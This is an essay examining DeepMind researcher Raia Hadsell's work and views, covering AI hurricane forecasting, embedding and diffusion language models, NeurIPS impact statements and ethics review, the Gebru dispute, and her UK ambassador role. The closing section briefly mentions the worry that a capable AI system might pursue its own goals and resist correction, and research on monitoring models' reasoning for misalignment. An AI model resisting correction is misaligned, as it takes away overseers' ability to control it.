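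This score treats each place separately, which could in principle lead to forecasts that make no sense as a whole. FGN avoids this because the same 32 numbers alter the network everywhere on the globe, which makes a storm more likely to shift as a unit.

Hadsell's description of FGN as a network that learns about cyclones directly fits a later version. Alet and colleagues trained the original on general weather data. For the later version, DeepMind trained one network on both global weather and expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it learned to predict a storm's path, strength and size as part of the forecast. With GraphCast, a separate program had searched the finished forecasts for cyclones.

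Google DeepMind found that its three-day forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts, a gain that took conventional forecasting roughly a decade. Hadsell oversees research of this kind but did not co-write any of these weather papers.

### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Real seasons are a harder test because nobody can tune a model to storms that have not yet formed. The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy said that by the end of that season the model was already among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms. It also helped the center warn that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica.

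The model did even better on storm tracks in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the center's official ones. The model beat the official forecast at most lead times for the second year running, which is impressive because the official forecasters could see and use its output. However, its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as theirs, and a method that blends and corrects several models did better.

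Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October, followed the same pattern. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late. But the center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

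These results have caveats. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, as NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) confirms, so most of the 2026 evidence comes from the Pacific. The season's figures came from James Franklin and the Isaias analysis from Wallace Hogsett's company. Both men are former National Hurricane Center officials, but they also co-authored DeepMind's cyclone paper. The model's forecasts can also jump from one run to the next. Human forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid this, because a town can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

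DeepMind now runs 1,000 forecasts per cyclone instead of 50. A set of 50 will miss an outcome with a 1% chance about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 will almost never miss it. But more forecasts do not help if the network misjudges how likely the extreme outcome is, and it has few examples of the rarest storms to learn from. Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, called for more rigorous testing before public agencies widely adopt such models.

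### How far the weather supports her thesis

Hadsell's recipe clearly works for weather, though "enough data from a complex system" makes it sound simpler than it was. GraphCast and GenCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists had spent decades preparing. It uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between scattered observations. Physics models are "really good at telling us about the past and the present", Ferran Alet of DeepMind told Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, while AI is better at predicting the future.

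A lot of data was not always enough either. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note that AI weather models persistently underestimate the strength of cyclones. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple historical average. A correction the centre introduced in August cut the errors to a third when tested on that season. DeepMind did better with records of the storms themselves, which suggests that the choice of data matters as much as the amount.

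Biology offers a similar success in DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins after learning from structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory over decades. Air Street Press summarises Hadsell as saying that the data for such systems already exist but the models have barely been built. That is hard to reconcile with robotics, where a shortage of data is the main obstacle. In the abstract for her CERN talk, *Frontier of Intelligence*, Hadsell also mentions modelling the world's species and climate, and acknowledges "important questions about the methods, the results".

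### Two examples closer to language

Gemini Embedding 2 turns text, sound, images or video into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the inputs are related. Hadsell compared this to the "Jennifer Aniston cell", a small group of neurons that responds to the actress whether a person sees her picture, hears her voice or reads her name. Training pulls related examples together and pushes unrelated ones apart, an idea that goes back to Hadsell's doctoral work on Siamese networks. A user can search a video archive with a written sentence, without first converting the videos to text.

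The length of the list is adjustable because the network learns to put a usable summary in the first few hundred numbers and finer detail in the rest. If a full embedding had 2,048 numbers, a search could compare only the first 256 for each of a million documents, an eighth of the work, and then use the full lists to rank the best 20. However, the second stage cannot recover a good document that the first stage missed.

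Hadsell said one embedding can cover 128 seconds of video or a full PDF, but Google's published limits are 120 seconds and six pages. She called the embedding's quality state of the art but gave no benchmark result.

DiffusionGemma, which DeepMind released two days before her June talk, applies GenCast's general method to text. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a noisy block of text and cleans up the whole block over several steps, so it can revise the beginning to fit the end. Hadsell showed an example in which it produced a wrong answer in the first step, began to revise it in the second and corrected it in the third. She argued that this method suits puzzles such as sudoku, in which every square depends on the others.

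The method can be much faster, because an ordinary model needs 200 passes to write 200 tokens, while a diffusion model might write the same block in ten. But each pass must process the whole block, and stopping early leaves less chance to fix mistakes. DeepMind released the model as an experiment, not as a replacement for the standard Gemma 4 models, and Air Street Press mentions trade-offs without saying what they are. Hadsell also overstates the contrast with ordinary models. They can't change a token once they have written it, but many now work through a problem at length and correct themselves before giving an answer.

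Neither example supports a clean break with language. DiffusionGemma is a language model, and DeepMind built Gemini Embedding 2 from Gemini.

### The argument over coding

The main objection to Hadsell's priorities is that language models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics, and these skills help with almost everything else. A system that writes good research software can speed up work on weather, robots and biology at once, so coding may be the biggest root node by her own test.

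This became a public criticism of Google in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quotes Dan Shipper, head of the AI company Every, who wrote that Google had to catch up on coding to be competitive. He added that Hassabis thought other directions, such as world models, mattered more to his long-term goal.

Three DeepMind engineers blamed delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the neglect of coding, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). A Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in coding and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and said its teams were focused on doing so. Google did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays, and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

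The engineers' account does not show that research like Hadsell's was to blame. One of them said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Search and chat are both largely language products, so the company may have chosen the wrong use of language models.

Hadsell had a chance to respond on 30 September, in her 25-minute session at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Future conference, but no report or recording of it seems to be available. The programme listed reasoning, agents and "real-world execution" as topics. The organisers may have written that description, so it is not evidence that she had changed her mind.

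Weather research, at least, takes very little computing power from Gemini. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 900 chip-days, and training the four FGN networks took about 2,000. Training a leading language model takes thousands of chips for months, so cancelling the weather work would barely help Google catch up in coding. World models probably use far more computing power, so the case for cutting them back is stronger, especially since they have not yet produced anything as useful as a hurricane forecast.

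Hadsell's claim is more convincing for the field as a whole than for any one company. Most laboratories already work on language, so one more team doing so is unlikely to change much, whereas a few dozen people at DeepMind and its partners greatly improved hurricane forecasting. A company that has fallen behind in coding has more reason to move people into it, but Google is rich enough to pay for both coding and research beyond language.

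## What she says researchers owe society

Hadsell thinks researchers owe society more than a choice of useful problems. In a 2021 talk at the Lesbians Who Tech Pride Summit, reported by VentureBeat, she argued that responsible AI is everyone's job. She said regulators, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers have a critical role, but she was more interested in what scientists could do themselves.

### Where the harms come from

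Hadsell traced the harms of AI to data, algorithms and applications. A data set built from the words and pictures of millions of people carries their prejudices, and a model trained on it can make them worse. Researchers have often gathered such data with too little regard for privacy or consent, which she blamed on "the irresponsible enthusiasm of a young PhD student".

Algorithms are hard to judge because they are general. Hadsell pointed out that the same algorithm can produce deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) and predict the weather. GenCast, a later weather model, is a diffusion model, as are many of the programs that make fake photographs. Someone who improves the general method may improve both. Whether harm follows depends on the application, which the inventor may never hear about.

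Hadsell said that many researchers tend to reject responsibility for the wider effects of AI. She recalled a colleague who had written a paper about a new algorithm but refused to discuss its possible effects, saying that a scientist can't speculate about the future. Hadsell replied that the colleague had already speculated in the paper by promising, in her admittedly exaggerated summary, that the algorithm would cure cancer, ease climate change and bring peace.

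Her reply exposes a double standard, but the colleague could also have fixed it by deleting the promises. Harms may also be harder to foresee than benefits, because authors usually have a good use in mind, while misuse depends on strangers. Still, authors are among the people best placed to know what their method makes easier, and they can explain that without predicting who will misuse it.

### The rules she brought to NeurIPS

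Reviewers for NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, had judged papers on technical merit alone. Hadsell tried to change this as one of the conference's four programme chairs in 2020. According to VentureBeat, she initiated a broader impact statement in every paper, covering possible good and bad effects on society, and a pool of ethics advisers for controversial submissions.

Technical reviewers could flag a submission, but the advisers saw it only if its technical reviews were also strong. They saw 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. The chairs rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic data set. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that the chairs could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the four rejections, since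 all 13 papers had strong technical reviews.

The statements affected everyone, and some people disliked them. Hadsell said she "didn't make a lot of friends" and that there were some tears, but some authors later told her that the exercise had been valuable and had even given them ideas for new research.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average was 169 words, about one short paragraph. Authors could write that a statement was "not applicable", and about 10% effectively did so. Effort depended heavily on the subject:

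| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Ninety percent of papers included a statement, but fewer took it seriously. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read only the 361 shorter ones by hand, so 70 words of padding would have counted as one.

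They also found that the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and that only 37% contained any synonym for "limitation". They admit that this is a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any word for "positive". But the result is consistent with a closer reading by Nanayakkara and colleagues, who analysed 300 of the statements and found that some authors mentioned harms only briefly, left them out or denied that there were any. The issues they found most often were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% of the statements discussed effects on work.

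At the other extreme, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 devoted 4,337 words to issues such as misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The rule allowed researchers like these to do thorough work but gave others little reason to try.

### From a statement to a checklist

The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021 new programme chairs replaced it with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* as a response to authors who wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, but the chairs told them that answering "no" was not a ground for rejection.

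The chairs wanted authors to think about harms while writing the paper, not add a paragraph at the end. But from 2021 any discussion of harms counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement, so it took space from the rest of the paper. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but Ashurst and colleagues noted that authors could use the extra page for something else.

The checklist still applies in 2026. Under its guidelines, NeurIPS will reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. The question now covers positive as well as negative effects. Researchers doing foundational work don't have to invent distant dangers, but they should point out any direct path to a harmful use. The guidance reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes an example close to Hadsell's own, that better generative models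 could help people make deepfakes for disinformation.

Ethics review has continued too. NeurIPS (2026) was still recruiting ethics reviewers in its May newsletter, ahead of its December conference. Hadsell was also right that other conferences were following. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines and strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work, but did not require it.

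### Whether it became a formality

In the 2021 talk, Hadsell called the statements "only a start" and warned that such reviews could turn into "tick-box formalities". There was already some evidence for her worry. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed authors about their statements. The vast majority said they had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one, though 16% had asked someone else for help.

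The checklist makes it even easier to give a minimal answer. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper from November, answers "No" and explains that it briefly mentions a benefit (making it harder to fish for significant results) but addresses no harms. This is honest and within the rules. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), from the same month, justifies its answer with a phrase about its "deep benchmark analysis", which describes the research and not its effect on anyone. These are only two papers, and neither topic is obviously dangerous, but the answers took almost no thought.

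Larger samples from other fields show a similar pattern. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) gathered 1,580 ethics statements from ACL, a leading conference on language processing. An earlier study had found only 90, so the practice had spread, but the statements from 2023 were shorter on average than those from 2022, perhaps because they had become more concise or more routine. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) examined 25 prominent papers and ends with a deliberately useless ethics statement of its own, which assures readers that the papers were obtained legally.

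The ethics reviews involve more scrutiny because someone other than the author looks at the paper, but reviewers first have to notice a problem. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. As part of a wider experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have given an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the committees did better than chance. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about one time in seven.

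In about a quarter of the cases with two ethics reviewers, the experts also disagreed about whether the paper had an ethical issue. Late in the process, the chairs had to search submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and withdrawn data sets that nobody had flagged.

When reviews took place, they sometimes changed the papers. The chairs made eight acceptances conditional on ethical improvements, and all eight papers eventually appeared. They rejected one paper because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. Bengio and colleagues described the aim as educational, and the results were respectable by that standard because authors responded to 31% of the reviews and some improved their work.

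Later figures are harder to interpret. The share of flagged papers fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (2023), the ethics chairs saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers might equally have been looking less carefully.

Hadsell's warning therefore seems to have come true for the typical paper, and her point about algorithms helps explain why. If a method can be used for both weather forecasting and forgery, its inventor can either list every conceivable use or write something vague, and a busy author will be vague. Statements work better when a paper is about a specific product, data set or group of people. But we can't tell from counts of words and flags whether anybody changed their research. The most direct evidence that anyone did is Hadsell's report of what authors told her, though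 she had introduced the rule herself.

In December 2021, Hadsell launched the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) with Kyunghyun Cho and Hugo Larochelle, who had been general chair of NeurIPS 2020. Its gentler policy, set out in the template for authors, makes the broader impact statement optional but lets reviewers ask for one if a paper worries them. This avoids thousands of empty statements, but it relies on reviewers to spot the papers that need one, which the NeurIPS experiment suggests they do unreliably.

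### Timnit Gebru and the employer's veto

A listener at Hadsell's 2021 talk raised a harder objection, asking how she could build a culture of responsibility if Google rejected people who spoke about the harm its research might do. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

Gebru says that Google fired her by email after she refused to retract the research. Thousands of Google employees called it a "retaliatory firing". Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived too late for proper internal review and had ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google had declined them and accepted her decision to leave. On both accounts,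 Google's managers could decide whether its researchers published a paper about the risks of a technology that Google was developing.

Hadsell replied that she knew no more than was already public. She said that DeepMind wanted its publications to express all the voices there, and that everyone should have the chance to speak about the ethics and risks of AI. She was describing values and did not say what would happen if a DeepMind manager wanted to stop a paper. It was reasonable for her not to judge a case in another part of the company. She is closer to such questions now, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI laboratories, in 2023, and she helps run one of the combined company's research divisions.

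The case exposes a weakness in relying on researchers' own sense of duty. A conference can require impact statements only for papers submitted to it, so a company can avoid the whole process by withholding a paper. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers who do publish have an incentive to focus on minor risks, or on ones that don't threaten their employer. About 39% of the 2020 papers had at least one author from industry, and over 16% had one from Alphabet, so a single company's habits can affect a large part of the field. Authors opted out of the statement in 7% of papers written entirely in industry, compared with 11% of academic papers, but the statements that companies did write were not necessarily frank.

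A compulsory rule gives employees some protection. A researcher who wants to describe a danger can tell a reluctant manager that the conference won't accept the paper without it. That argument has been weaker since 2021, when the conference began accepting "no" as an answer. It would have done little for Gebru, because her whole paper was about risks, not just a paragraph at the end. Researchers can do what Hadsell asks only if their employers let them, for example by giving the final say over papers on risk to someone with no stake in the product.

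### UK AI Ambassador

In November 2025 the UK government appointed Hadsell as one of three AI Ambassadors, together with Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the bank Monzo, and the economist Simon Johnson. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the AI minister gave her the job of championing the UK's place "at the forefront of AI innovation and security" (Narayan, 2025). Blomfield was to help start-ups, and Johnson was to encourage businesses and public services to use AI.

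The letter is mostly about investment, jobs and growth, and says that the ambassadors will help maximise the benefits of AI for Britain. Hadsell writes on her website that she was honoured by the appointment. She describes her role as helping to strengthen UK collaboration on frontier AI and championing "responsible, high-impact" science. The minister's description of her role does not include the word "responsible".

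Hadsell's government role takes very little time. Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, puts the commitment at two days a year from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. By comparison, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to spend 26 days a year chairing the International AI Safety Report. Hadsell's first term has now ended, though the government may have renewed it.

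The role could conflict with her work at Google, since she was promoting British AI on behalf of a government that deals with her employer. On 10 December 2025, less than three weeks after her appointment, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the UK. It gives British scientists priority access to several of the company's AI systems, including its WeatherNext forecasting models, which come from the kind of research she oversees. There is no evidence that she was involved in the agreement, and negotiations had probably begun long before she became an ambassador.

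DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, a voluntary 36-month agreement, states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. It also states that the agreement is not intended to create a conflict of interest over future purchases. These general terms on procurement do not cover an employee who advises or represents the government, and ministers do not seem to have explained publicly how they handle Hadsell's case. Two days a year leave little room for influence, but the government could easily publish a simple rule, such as keeping her out of any discussion of Google.

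### Severe risks and regulation

The dangers Hadsell described in 2021 were bias, loss of privacy, deepfakes and growing inequality. They come from people misusing AI or from systems that treat people unfairly. Researchers who worry about severe risks are often concerned instead that a very capable system might pursue its own goals and resist correction.

Hadsell was a guest on a 2019 episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast* in which the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked how people could use AI safely in the real world. Fry also visited the company's robotics laboratory, where robot arms were learning to pick up plastic bricks. The other guests included Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, who both worked on AI safety. But Hadsell's research was in robotics, and the published notes do not link her to any particular view about safety.

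Her remark that regulators have a critical role is similarly broad. It is compatible with light rules on data or with strict licensing of the most powerful models, and it does not imply that she supports a pause in development. DeepMind's policies do not settle what she thinks either. For example, the company has a research agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the research as including work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that it is misaligned. Hadsell's ambassador role also covered AI security, but the agreement is between her employer and the institute, and is not evidence of her own views on losing control of AI.
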